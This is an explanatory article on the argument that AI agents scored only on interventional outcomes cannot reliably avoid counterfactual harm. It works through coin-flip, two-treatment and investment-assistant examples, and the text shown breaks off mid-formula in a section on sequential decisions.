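# The argument that purely interventional objectives cannot make AI agents harm-averse

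## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Counterfactual harm is a measure of how much worse off an action leaves a person than some other action would have. Richens, Beard and Thompson defined it mathematically in *Counterfactual harm* (NeurIPS 2022, main track) and argued that an AI agent cannot reliably avoid doing harm if its score depends only on the outcomes its actions bring about. Whether an action harmed someone depends on what would have happened to that person otherwise, which can differ between two situations even when every outcome statistic is the same.

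The claim matters because most software agents get their goals in this form. A designer writes down or trains a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent looks for the actions with the highest average score. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for harm from the usual score, which gives utility minus λ times harm, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then accepts one unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. But it cannot calculate the penalty from outcome statistics alone.

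### A lost bet

*Causal Inference*, a review of the field by Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), uses a coin flip to show what kind of knowledge is missing. A contestant is offered $10,000 for calling the flip correctly, calls heads and loses. On average, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, because either call wins half the time and is worth $5,000 on average. But on this flip the coin landed tails, so this contestant would have won the $10,000 by calling tails.

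The question about calling heads in general is interventional because it concerns what would happen if everybody took a given action, regardless of what actually happened to any of them. Its answer comes from the interventional distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome when someone imposes the action. An ideal randomised trial would reveal these probabilities. The question about the lost flip is counterfactual. Given what actually happened to one person, it concerns how things would have gone for them under a different action.

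Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, arranges causal questions on a ladder. The bottom rung holds questions about association, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. Interventional questions are on the next rung, and counterfactual questions are at the top. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the upper two with a headache. "Will aspirin cure it?" is interventional, and "was it the aspirin that stopped it?" is counterfactual. Questions about harm resemble the counterfactual one. A patient who asks whether a drug harmed them wants to know what happened in their own case, and the drug's average effect is not enough to establish that.

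### Structural causal models and potential outcomes

Both kinds of question have precise answers in a structural causal model. The model consists of a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. The noise is the only source of randomness, so once its value is fixed, the equations determine everything else.

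The coin game needs two variables, the call G and the prize Y, with an arrow from G to Y. The noise in Y is the coin C, which lands heads or tails with probability 1/2 each. The equation for the prize is:

Y = $10,000 if G = C, and Y = 0 otherwise.

Modeling an intervention means replacing whatever normally decides G with a constant, such as "heads", and leaving the rest of the model alone. Averaging over the coin then gives a 1/2 chance of the prize. Computing a counterfactual also requires first updating the noise based on what happened. The contestant called heads and lost, so C was tails. Setting G to "tails" and recomputing Y with that same coin then gives $10,000 with certainty.

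The updating step can greatly change the answer to a counterfactual question. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, gives the example of a lawn that turns green if it rains or if the sprinkler runs, and a sprinkler that runs whenever it is not raining. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green, and we ask whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. Before anyone looks, the chance of rain is 30%. Seeing the sprinkler on lowers that chance to zero, because the sprinkler never runs in the rain, so the grass would not have been green without it.

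Statisticians often describe the same matter in terms of potential outcomes. Y_heads is what a given contestant would win by calling heads, and Y_tails is what the same contestant would win by calling tails. Both are defined before the call, but only one can ever be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

A randomised trial solves part of this problem. It assigns half the contestants to call heads and half to call tails, so we can estimate the distributions of Y_heads and Y_tails separately. But we see only one of the two outcomes for each contestant, so the trial cannot show their joint distribution, which is how the two go together in the same person. A second game illustrates this, where the organiser pays $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the contestant called. The probabilities for a single contestant are as follows.

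| What the contestant would win | Prize for a correct call | Prize whenever the coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 with either call | 0 | 1/2 |
| $10,000 with heads, nothing with tails | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nothing with heads, $10,000 with tails | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nothing with either call | 0 | 1/2 |

In both games, contestants win half the time whether they call heads or tails. An experimenter who sees the calls and payouts but never the coin could not tell the games apart, no matter how many contestants played. But a contestant who called heads and lost would have won the money by calling tails in one game, and would still have lost in the other.

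Wang and colleagues note that even a randomised experiment, however large or well designed, cannot reveal the dependence between potential outcomes. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem: for almost all structural causal models, information from one rung of the ladder is not enough to answer every question on the rungs above it. They give the example of patients who went untreated and died. These patients cannot be brought back and treated, so nobody can sample how they would have fared. Someone who knows the full model can still work it out, and in the paper's invented population, about 2% of those patients would have lived with treatment.

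Trials do limit the joint distribution. The share of people who would do well under one action and badly under another cannot exceed the share who do well under the first or the share who do badly under the second. If 90% of patients recover with a drug and 90% recover without it, the share who would recover only without the drug could be anything from 0 to 10%. In the coin games the range is 0 to 1/2, and each game is at one end of it.

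Anyone who specifies a structural causal model therefore makes two separable assumptions, one about the interventional distributions and one about how each person's outcomes under different interventions are related. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes an equivalent kind of model that keeps the two apart, so that a modeller can change the second, counterfactual assumption without changing anything that experiments can test. The two games differ only in this counterfactual assumption.

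### Harm as a comparison with a default

Richens and colleagues start from a definition of harm that moral philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. As Klocksiem summarises it in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), someone suffers harm when things go worse for her than they otherwise would have. A thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich, because the winner would otherwise have had the whole jackpot. Likewise, someone benefits when things go better for her than they otherwise would have. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts this account with causal accounts, on which a decision harms a person if it causes a harm. Richens and colleagues argue that causal accounts also depend on counterfactuals, because formal methods for deciding what caused what rely on them.

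The word "otherwise" causes two problems. It is usually read as "had the act not been done", which does not settle what would have been done instead. If a doctor can choose among three treatments, not giving one of them leaves the other two and the option of doing nothing. The usual reading also turns failures to help into harms. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, and he would have been happier had she done so, then on this reading she has harmed him, which hardly anyone would accept.

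Richens and colleagues therefore require anyone applying their definition to choose a default action and measure harm against it. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, she does Bob no harm by keeping them. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the sensible default is that she hands them over, so keeping them does harm him. They offer no general rule for choosing the default. They compare it with the control group in a trial, which researchers must also choose before "the effect of the treatment" means anything. The default action never counts as harmful, because it is compared with itself. In their view, the default is only a baseline for measuring harm and need not be morally right.

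With a default in place, harm becomes a number. For each person, take the utility under the default minus the utility under the action, and count it as zero if the action did at least as well. The average over people is the expected harm:

expected harm of a = Σ P(Y_a = y, Y_default = y*) × max{0, U(default, y*) − U(a, y)},

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes y and y*. Expected benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. The probability in the formula is the joint one, and that is how the counterfactual enters.

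If calling tails is the default in the coin games and utility is measured in dollars, then calling heads has an expected harm of 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000 and an expected benefit of $5,000 in the game where a correct call wins the prize. In the game where the prize depends on the coin alone, both are zero. (The account counts an unlucky guess as a harm, which may sound odd.) In both games, expected benefit minus expected harm is zero, and so is the difference in expected winnings between the two calls. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility, because each person's gain minus loss is their utility under the action minus their utility under the default. Researchers can therefore learn from a trial how far expected benefit exceeds expected harm, but not how large either one is.

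*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) objects that the joint probabilities are fundamentally unobservable. It proposes an "interventionist" measure of harm instead, which uses only averages under one action at a time, so researchers can estimate it whenever they can estimate average effects. However, this measure cannot distinguish between the two coin games.

### What counts as an interventional objective

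Richens and colleagues call their target a "factual objective function". "Interventional objective" is a more telling name, because what matters is which probabilities go into the score. By their definition, such an objective is the expected value of a fixed function J of the action a, the context x and the outcome y:

score of a in context x = Σ P(y | a, x) × J(a, x, y), summed over outcomes y.

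The context is whatever the agent knows beforehand, such as a patient's age and history. Under the assumption that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, P(y | a, x) is the interventional distribution, so an agent can estimate the score from data without a structural causal model.

This definition covers expected utility, with J as the utility function, as well as the cost functions of statistical decision theory and the cumulative reward that reinforcement-learning agents maximise. It also covers treatment effects, because the control group's average is the same whichever treatment is under review, so ranking treatments by effect is the same as ranking them by expected outcome. Richens and colleagues also include user ratings and the reward models that developers train on them. This is their boldest inclusion, since a human rater may well consider harm when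 giving a rating. But once the ratings have become a fixed function of action, context and outcome, the agent gets the same score in any two environments with the same interventional distributions.

The objective J can depend on the action, so a designer can penalize a death after one drug more than a death after another. This can be enough to steer an agent away from the more harmful drug in a single known environment. The dispute is over whether the same J still works when the environment changes.

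Variance penalties fall just outside the definition of a factual objective. An investor who maximises expected return minus β times the variance uses only interventional distributions, but no fixed J has that score as its expected value. Suppose an investment returns $0 for certain in one environment, $100 for certain in another, and either amount with equal probability in a third. Under any fixed J, the third score must be the average of the other two. With the variance penalty, the scores are 0, 100 and 50 − 2,500β, so the third is below the average of 50. Richens and colleagues still treat risk aversion as a factual objective. This doesn't affect the argument, because their proof requires only that the score stays the same whenever the interventional distributions do.

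### The theorem and the two-sided version

The result has been stated in stronger and looser forms. In their abstract, Richens and colleagues write that algorithms without counterfactual reasoning are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies following distributional shifts". Richens also gave a talk titled *Counterfactual reasoning is necessary for avoiding harm* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Causal Incentives, a research group that uses causal models to study AI agents, speaks of a need for "a causal understanding of the world". That wording is looser still, because knowing what each action does on average is already causal understanding, and the argument is that this knowledge is not enough.

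The theorem depends on two definitions. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least equal expected utility and less expected harm. An outcome shift is a change in the noise or the mechanism that produces outcomes, with everything else unchanged. The published theorem is that for every interventional objective, there is some outcome shift after which a policy that maximises the objective takes a strictly harmful action. Its one condition is that the user's preferences depend on outcomes for the default action and at least two others, meaning that the best result of any one of these actions beats the worst result of any other. Without this condition, an agent could sometimes choose correctly while ignoring outcomes.

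The objective J is fixed first, and the shift is then chosen to defeat it. Retraining the agent in the new environment does not help if J stays the same, but the theorem does not rule out that someone who understood the shift could write a new J to suit it. The theorem also does not show how common the damaging shifts are. The phrase "following distributional shifts" in the paper's abstract means following certain shifts.

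The result is often confused with a different claim, that an interventional objective either ignores harm or forbids beneficial acts. This claim concerns an agent that can always choose the default action. If the figures for an act are compatible both with its harming many people and with its harming nobody, the agent must either approve the act in both cases or refuse it in both. It therefore either accepts the harm in the first case or gives up a harmless benefit in the second.

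The difference shows up with a very simple objective that gives one point for the default action and nothing for any other. It fits the definition, with J depending only on the action. An agent that follows it always takes the default, so it never harms anyone by the paper's measure, whatever the shift. Read literally, the published theorem rules out such an objective. The proof reaches its conclusion only by restricting the agent to two options, neither of which is the plain default. The two-sided version allows for this agent, because it covers agents that do neither harm nor good.

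## Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual Harm*, by Richens and colleagues, opens with an invented disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The paper uses this example because the two treatments have the same survival rate.

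An agent that scores the treatments only by how many patients survive has no reason to prefer either. But the disease causes all 20 deaths under treatment 1, whereas the drug causes all 20 under treatment 2, and some of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues see this as an ethical difference and write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

### Eight kinds of patient

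To count the patients whom treatment 2 harms, we need to know how each patient would have fared under each option. An appendix to the paper provides a structural causal model with three hidden traits as the noise. Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they recover untreated. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, so it does nothing for them. Twenty percent have an allergy that doctors cannot foresee and that makes treatment 2 fatal. The three traits are statistically independent.

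Write Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 for a patient's potential outcomes with no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2, where 1 means survival and 0 means death. The equations are:

Y_0 = 1 if the patient is robust, and 0 otherwise.

Y_1 = 1 if the patient is robust or not resistant, and 0 otherwise.

Y_2 = 1 if the patient is not allergic, and 0 otherwise.

Three yes-or-no traits make eight kinds of patient, and the share of each kind is the product of the probabilities of its traits. For example, 24% of patients (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) are robust, not resistant and not allergic.

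| Robust | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Patients per 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 24 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | lives | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24 | dies | lives | lives |
| no | no | yes | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
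| no | yes | no | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | dies | dies | dies |
| **Survivors** | | | | **50** | **80** | **80** |

A randomised trial of all three options would reveal only the bottom row.

### Harm and benefit against no treatment

Richens and colleagues define harm first for a patient whose outcome is already known. With no treatment as the default, and leaving out the patient's medical history to keep the notation short, the harm and benefit of action a after outcome y are:

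harm(a, y) = Σ P(Y_0 = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(0, y*) − U(a, y)}

benefit(a, y) = Σ P(Y_0 = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(a, y) − U(0, y*)}

Each sum runs over the outcomes y* the patient might have had without treatment, weighted by their probability given what actually happened. Survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0.

Suppose a patient takes treatment 2 and dies. The death shows that the patient was allergic, but not whether they were robust. They would still have had a 1/2 chance of recovering untreated, so the harm is 0.5. A patient who dies after treatment 1, however, must have been resistant and not robust. They would have died without treatment too, so the harm is zero.

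Neither treatment harmed the patients who survived it, but each may have benefited some of them. Of the 80 survivors of treatment 1, 50 are robust and would have lived regardless, so the average benefit to a survivor is 30/80 = 0.375. Of the 80 survivors of treatment 2, 40 are robust, so the average benefit is 40/80 = 0.5.

A doctor choosing a treatment does not yet know the outcome, so they have to average over the possibilities. The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and its expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0.2 × 0 = 0, and its expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3.

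We can also read these figures directly from the table, because with utilities of 0 and 1 the averages reduce to two joint probabilities:

expected harm of a = P(Y_0 = 1, Y_a = 0)

expected benefit of a = P(Y_0 = 0, Y_a = 1)

Treatment 2 harms the 6 + 4 patients who are robust and allergic, and it benefits the 24 + 16 who are neither. Treatment 1 harms nobody and benefits the 24 + 6 who are neither robust nor resistant. (It cures 60 patients but benefits only 30, since half of those it cures would have recovered anyway.)

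Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but its expected harm is 0.1 because half of those patients would have died of the disease anyway, and so are no worse off than with no treatment. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reject this way of counting in *Quantifying Harm*. They point out that the drug kills these patients before the disease can, so it causes their deaths too, and they put its harm at 0.2. They put the harm of treatment 1 at 0.16 because they compare it with treatment 2 as well as with no treatment.

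Philosophers call cases like this pre-emption. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob loses his clubs whatever Alice does, yet it seems obvious that she harms him. Richens and colleagues account for this by measuring "path-specific" harm, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. They hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs and ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen them either. Bob would still have his clubs, so Alice did him direct harm.

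The same method would give treatment 2 a direct harm of 0.2 in a model that separates deaths from the drug and deaths from the disease. If we hold fixed that the disease did not kill the allergic patients, all 20 would have lived without the drug. Richens and colleagues regard total harm and direct harm as answers to different questions, and they use total harm to compare the two treatments. Treatment 2 is more harmful by any of these measures.

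The figure of 0.1 also depends on assuming that allergy and robustness are independent, since the same survival rates are compatible with other figures. Zero harm for treatment 1 is more certain because it follows from the description of the treatment, which either cures a patient or leaves the disease unchanged.

Harm cannot always be calculated from survival rates alone. Richens and colleagues note that if outcomes with and without treatment are independent, harm reduces to an ordinary kind of risk, the share who would live untreated multiplied by the share who die when treated. For treatment 2, this gives the correct harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It also gives 0.1 for treatment 1, but the true figure is zero. The outcomes there are far from independent, because everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died without it.

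### Why the extra harm cancels out

An action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This rule, which the coin games illustrated, is Theorem 1 of the paper. The proof starts from the fact that each person's benefit minus harm equals their utility under the action minus their utility under the default.

Averaging over everyone gives:

expected benefit − expected harm = Σ P(Y_a = y, Y_0 = y*) × [U(a, y) − U(0, y*)]

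The term U(a, y) does not depend on y*, so for that term we can add up the joint probabilities over y*, which leaves P(Y_a = y). In the same way, the term U(0, y*) needs only P(Y_0 = y*). The sum therefore splits in two:

Σ P(Y_a = y) × U(a, y) − Σ P(Y_0 = y*) × U(0, y*)

This is the expected utility of the action minus the expected utility of the default. The joint distribution has dropped out. (The first line of the published proof omits the star from one y*, a misprint that does not affect the result.)

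For the two treatments, the figures are as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility (survival rate) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Switching from treatment 1 to treatment 2 raises expected harm and expected benefit by 0.1 each, so the increases cancel. This happens whenever switching actions raises both by the same amount, however large. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore always willing to do more harm in return for an equal increase in benefit. So is an agent that maximises the average treatment effect, which is 0.3 for both treatments.

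An indifferent agent could choose either treatment, so any small advantage can decide the matter. If 19% of patients were allergic instead of 20%, treatment 2 would save 81 patients in 100. The agent would then prescribe it, with an expected harm of 0.095. In the original example, any positive harm aversion breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1.

### Whether doctors prefer treatment 1

Richens and colleagues cite no study for their claim that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Beckers and colleagues repeat the claim and agree that harm explains the preference, but they offer no data either.

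The most direct evidence comes from a survey of physicians at an academic medical centre. *How do physicians weigh iatrogenic complications?* (Cohen and Pauker, 1994) described a patient with a cerebral embolism and another with a life-threatening arrhythmia. In each case a drug could prevent a bad outcome, but it could also cause one that doctors couldn't distinguish from the natural one. The physicians stated how high the drug's risk would have to be for giving it and withholding it to be equally good. Someone who cares only about the outcome should name a risk equal to that of the disease. In 56% of the 230 responses, the physicians accepted less risk from the drug than from the disease, on average 0.53 times as much. When both risks are small, that ratio corresponds to a harm aversion of about 0.9. Cohen and Pauker concluded that some physicians give more weight to harm caused by treatment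 while others weigh the two equally, which supports a common preference but not a systematic one.

Results from South Asia suggest the opposite. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 242 mostly young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. It asked how much they would regret various deaths, with a natural death counting as 1. The median answer was 4 for a death from failing to treat, 3 for a death from unjustified treatment, and 1 for a death from justified treatment. Both treatments in the example are justified if the alternative is to do nothing, so these answers give little reason to expect a preference between them. However, regret after a death is not the same as a choice made beforehand.

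More recent interviews do show that fear of causing harm influences doctors' decisions. For *How are treatment decisions for myocardial infarction made*, Scott, Selman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior doctors in Britain about treating heart attacks in patients with kidney disease. Several worried more about harm from treatment than harm from inaction, and many described harm from treatment as their own fault. But when they discussed other doctors' decisions, they more often focused on delays and failures to treat. Such interviews cannot establish how common a preference is, but they do suggest that guilt may contribute to it, alongside concern for the patient.

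All three studies concern the choice between treating a patient and not treating them. None asked doctors to choose between two active treatments with the same survival rate, so the preference could be for doing nothing. That preference would not favour either treatment in the example. *Omission bias* is the usual name for judging harmful actions more severely than harmful failures to act. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

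Studies of laypeople are closer to the example in structure. In *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, Berman and Kupor (2020) asked people to imagine being a doctor who could withdraw life support from dying children to save money for cancer research. Only 29% would withdraw it from one child to save $60,000 when they could choose not to withdraw it at all. Other participants had to choose between withdrawing it from one child to save $800 and from two to save $50,000. Of these, 70% chose two, although the second death saved only $49,200 more, less than the $60,000 saved by the single death in the other version.

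This supports the intuition about treatment 1, because choosing it harms nobody. But it fits less well with a fixed harm aversion, which gives each additional unit of harm the same weight regardless of how much harm is unavoidable. If treatment 1 also harmed a few patients, Berman and Kupor's results suggest that people would be much less reluctant to choose treatment 2.

People can also dislike one cause of harm so much that they accept a greater total risk to avoid it. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff studied consumers who choose less protective safety products to eliminate a very small chance that the product itself will injure them. This tendency weakened when people were choosing for someone else, as doctors do. The preference may not be worth building into an AI agent, because people who choose this way are less safe overall.

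### Counting only deaths

Someone who counts only deaths would say neither treatment is better. With either treatment, 16 patients in 100 die who would have lived with the other. Those who live only with treatment 1 are the 10 who are robust and allergic (6 + 4 in the table) and the 6 who are allergic but neither robust nor resistant. The 16 who live only with treatment 2 are resistant but neither robust nor allergic. Nobody knows before treatment which patients these are, so a patient who only wants to survive has an 80% chance either way.

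This answer agrees with the interventionist measure that Sawant and Stensrud propose in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. By that measure, a treatment does harm if its expected utility is lower than that of the treatment it replaces, so replacing either of these treatments with the other does no harm. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) object more broadly to the idea that doctors should care about what would have happened under a treatment they did not give. They call this approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to cause real harm.

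Richens and colleagues could reply that ten of the 16 patients who die after treatment 2 would have lived without treatment, while all 16 who die after treatment 1 would have died anyway. The disagreement is over whether the doctor has a special obligation to those ten. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) treats this as a difference in what people value. A patient who accepts the counterfactual notion of harm adds it to an ordinary utility function, then maximises expected utility like anyone else. On that view, preferring treatment 1 is not a mistake in reasoning, but the survival figures don't require it.

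Even if only the number of deaths matters, knowing their causes can help doctors prevent them. If doctors could test for the allergy, they could give treatment 1 to the 20 allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else. All 80 others and 16 of the allergic patients would live, for a survival rate of 96%.

When the survival rates are equal, someone who counts only deaths can also accept choosing treatment 1, since no more patients die. Harm aversion can conflict with minimizing deaths when treatment 2 saves more people. Suppose only 14% of patients are allergic, so treatment 2 saves 86 in 100 while treatment 1 still saves 80. Treatment 2 now benefits 43 patients and harms 7, while treatment 1 benefits 30 and harms none. An agent with a harm aversion of 1, close to the average for the more cautious physicians in Cohen and Pauker's survey, accepts 7 units of harm only for at least 14 units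 of benefit. Treatment 2 offers only 13 more units of benefit than treatment 1, so the agent would prescribe treatment 1, and six more patients in every hundred would die.

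## An investment assistant: penalising harm compared with penalising risk

The agent that passed over treatment 2, although it saved more patients, was maximising the harm-penalised utility that *Counterfactual Harm* proposes. For an action a with outcome y, it is:

V(a, y) = U(a, y) − λ × harm(a, y)

With harm(a, y) and the harm aversion λ defined as before, a death scores 0 after treatment 1 and −0.5λ after treatment 2. On average, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

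In any one environment, V is an ordinary function of action and outcome. When the environment changes, an interventional objective keeps the same J, whereas a harm-averse agent recalculates the harm from its updated causal model, so V can change. If the allergy came to affect only patients who were not robust, survival rates could stay the same, but the agent would no longer penalise a death after treatment 2.

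### The exchange rate and the guarantee

Since an action's gain in expected utility over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, subtracting λ times the expected harm gives:

expected V = expected utility of the default + expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

The default's utility is the same whichever action the agent considers, so only the other two terms affect the choice. If one action does K more units of harm than another, it needs (1 + λ) × K more units of benefit to get the same score, which gives the exchange rate of 1 to 1 + λ. With λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary utility maximiser, and with a negative λ it would give up utility to do more harm.

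Theorem 2 of the paper states that for any positive λ, an agent that maximises expected V never takes a strictly harmful action. This holds for every environment, utility function and default. To prove it, suppose that a has the highest expected V but is strictly harmful. Then there is some other action a′ with

E[U | a′] ≥ E[U | a] and E[harm | a′] < E[harm | a].

Multiplying the second inequality by −λ reverses it, and adding the result to the first gives

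E[U | a′] − λ E[harm | a′] > E[U | a] − λ E[harm | a].

So a′ has a higher expected V than a, which contradicts the assumption. (The published proof has plus signs in front of λ in this last step, and with plus signs the inequality does not follow.)

The proof needs few assumptions, because any score that rises with utility and falls with some other quantity will be lower for an action that does worse on that quantity and no better on utility than an available alternative. Knowing the expected harm is harder. An agent with a wrong causal model can maximise its own estimate of V and still take strictly harmful actions.

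### Alice's options

Richens and colleagues compare harm aversion with risk aversion in an investment example. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and expects a normally distributed return, Y, with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can leave the investment alone, which is the default. It can also multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, so that she receives KY, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. Utility is the return in dollars.

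The assistant does not affect the market, so we can compare what Alice gets with what the same market would have paid her under the default. Multiplying by 20 changes her return by 19Y, which leaves her worse off only if Y is negative. That happens 15.9% of the time. For normal returns that share the same source of noise, the paper derives a formula for the average, which we can write as:

expected harm = s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

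Here d is the expected gain over the default, and s is the absolute difference between the two standard deviations. The functions φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. When the assistant multiplies by 20, d and s are both $1,900, so the harm is 1,900 × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about $158. When it cancels, d is −$20 and s is $100, so the harm is 100 × 0.3910 + 20 × 0.5793, or about $51.

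| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,058.30 | $158.30 |
| Add $10 | $110 | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $30.69 | $50.69 |

(The paper's appendix has a sign error in the harm of cancelling, which makes it come out at $30.69. None of the agents' choices depends on this.)

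### Three agents

An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A mean-variance agent maximises the expected return minus β times the variance, a standard approach in portfolio theory. (The paper writes λ for this weight too.) Its scores are:

multiply by K: 100K − 10,000βK²

add $10: 110 − 10,000β

cancel: 80

The best multiple is K = 1/(200β), up to the limit of 20, and below that limit it scores 1/(4β). This equals 80, the score for cancelling, when β = 1/320 = 0.003125. The agent multiplies the investment when β is smaller and cancels it when β is larger. K is still 1.6 at the switching point, so the agent goes straight from enlarging the investment to cancelling it. Adding $10 scores 78.75 at that point, slightly less than either alternative, and at every other value of β it scores less than at least one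 of them, so the agent never takes the free $10.

The harm-averse agent maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. Each unit added to the multiplier K brings $108.33 of benefit and $8.33 of harm, a ratio of 13 to 1 at every size of investment. When λ is below 12, the largest multiplier, 20, therefore scores higher than any other. Multiplying by 20 scores 2,000 − 158.3λ and adding $10 scores 110, so the agent multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and takes the $10 if it is higher. The agent never shrinks or cancels the investment, because both options do harm and lower the expected return.

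### Whose losses the penalty counts

The trade that adds $10 leaves Alice better off whatever the market does. But the mean-variance agent still deducts 10,000β from its score, because her return varies as much as it did before. All of that variation comes from the market and would exist without the assistant. Cancelling removes the variance and the penalty, although the investment would have paid Alice more than $80 about 58% of the time.

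Adjusting β cannot fix this, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the assistant can also sell Alice's shares and buy others, whose return has a mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $100 but is independent of the return on her current shares. Her return then has the same distribution as with the $10 trade, so any mean-variance agent gives the two options the same score. But the swap often leaves her with less than her current shares would have paid. Its expected harm is about $51.56 and its expected benefit about $61.56, whereas the $10 trade does no harm. A harm-averse agent prefers the $10 trade and, if λ is above about 0.19, also prefers leaving the investment alone to making the swap.

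### Whether mean-variance is a fair stand-in

Richens and colleagues conclude from the mean-variance agent's behaviour that "factual objectives (e.g. risk aversion)" cannot capture preferences about what caused an outcome. The swap is better evidence for this than the refusal of the $10, because the refusal depends heavily on the numbers. If the free gain were more than $11.25, a mean-variance agent would take it for some values of β.

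It also depends on how the example treats the money Alice puts in. Multiplying her investment by zero leaves her with nothing, while cancelling gives her $80, and multiplying by 20 requires no extra money. If each additional stake instead costs $80 and she keeps whatever the assistant does not invest, her final amount is KY − 80(K − 1). A mean-variance agent then takes the $10 whenever β is between about 0.0004 and 0.0026, and the harm-averse agent stops multiplying by 20 once λ exceeds about 0.63 rather than 11.9.

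Cancelling isn't necessarily a mistake either. When returns are normally distributed, the mean-variance agent ranks the options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with utility −exp(−2βy) would, and this is a textbook model of a cautious investor. If Alice is this cautious and cares only about how much money she ends up with, she would cancel the investment herself. The agent fails her only if she also minds losing a gain because of something her assistant did. The paper says only that she "may" see it this way.

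Some other interventional objectives would lead an agent to take the $10 trade. One example is a score that gives five points if Alice's return is at least −$100, plus one point if it is more than $80. In the original example, the $10 trade averages 5.53 points, the best multiple averages 5.47 and cancelling gets exactly 5. The score is contrived, and a designer who knew about the trade could just award a bonus for making it, as the paper acknowledges. The mean-variance agent is a fair example of a common approach to safety, but it does not represent every interventional objective, so the general claim needs the impossibility theorem.

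### A harm-averse agent can still gamble

At λ = 10, the harm-averse agent requires 11 units of benefit for each unit of harm, but it still multiplies Alice's investment by 20. That option scores 2,000 − 1,583 = 417, compared with 110 for the $10 trade. Alice would have about a 16% chance of losing money and a 1 in 44 chance of losing more than $2,000, and few people would want an assistant to take those risks with an $80 investment.

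The agent behaves this way because both its utility and its harm penalty are proportional to dollars. Multiplying the stake by twenty multiplies both the benefit and the harm by twenty, and the last $1,000 of a loss lowers the score no more than the first. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents can still have "poor risk aversion".

A designer can use both penalties. An agent multiplies the investment by 5 with β = 0.001 and no harm penalty, and by 20 with λ = 10 and no variance penalty. With both penalties at those values, it takes the $10, which scores 100. Leaving the investment alone scores 90, and every other option scores less. Alternatively, the designer can keep V as it is but use a utility function that gives more weight to large losses.

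### Decisions over time

Alice's assistant acts once, but many agents make a series of decisions in which each affects the situation they face next. Reinforcement-learning agents often handle this by estimating Q(a, s), the total reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. An appendix to *Counterfactual Harm* adds a harm penalty to the Bellman equation, which defines Q in terms of the next reward and the value of the state that follows:

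Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λ × harm(a, s, s′) + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(a′, s′)]

The outer sum runs over possible next states s′ and the inner one over next actions a′. R is the immediate reward, π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the agent will choose a′ next, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The harm of a step is:
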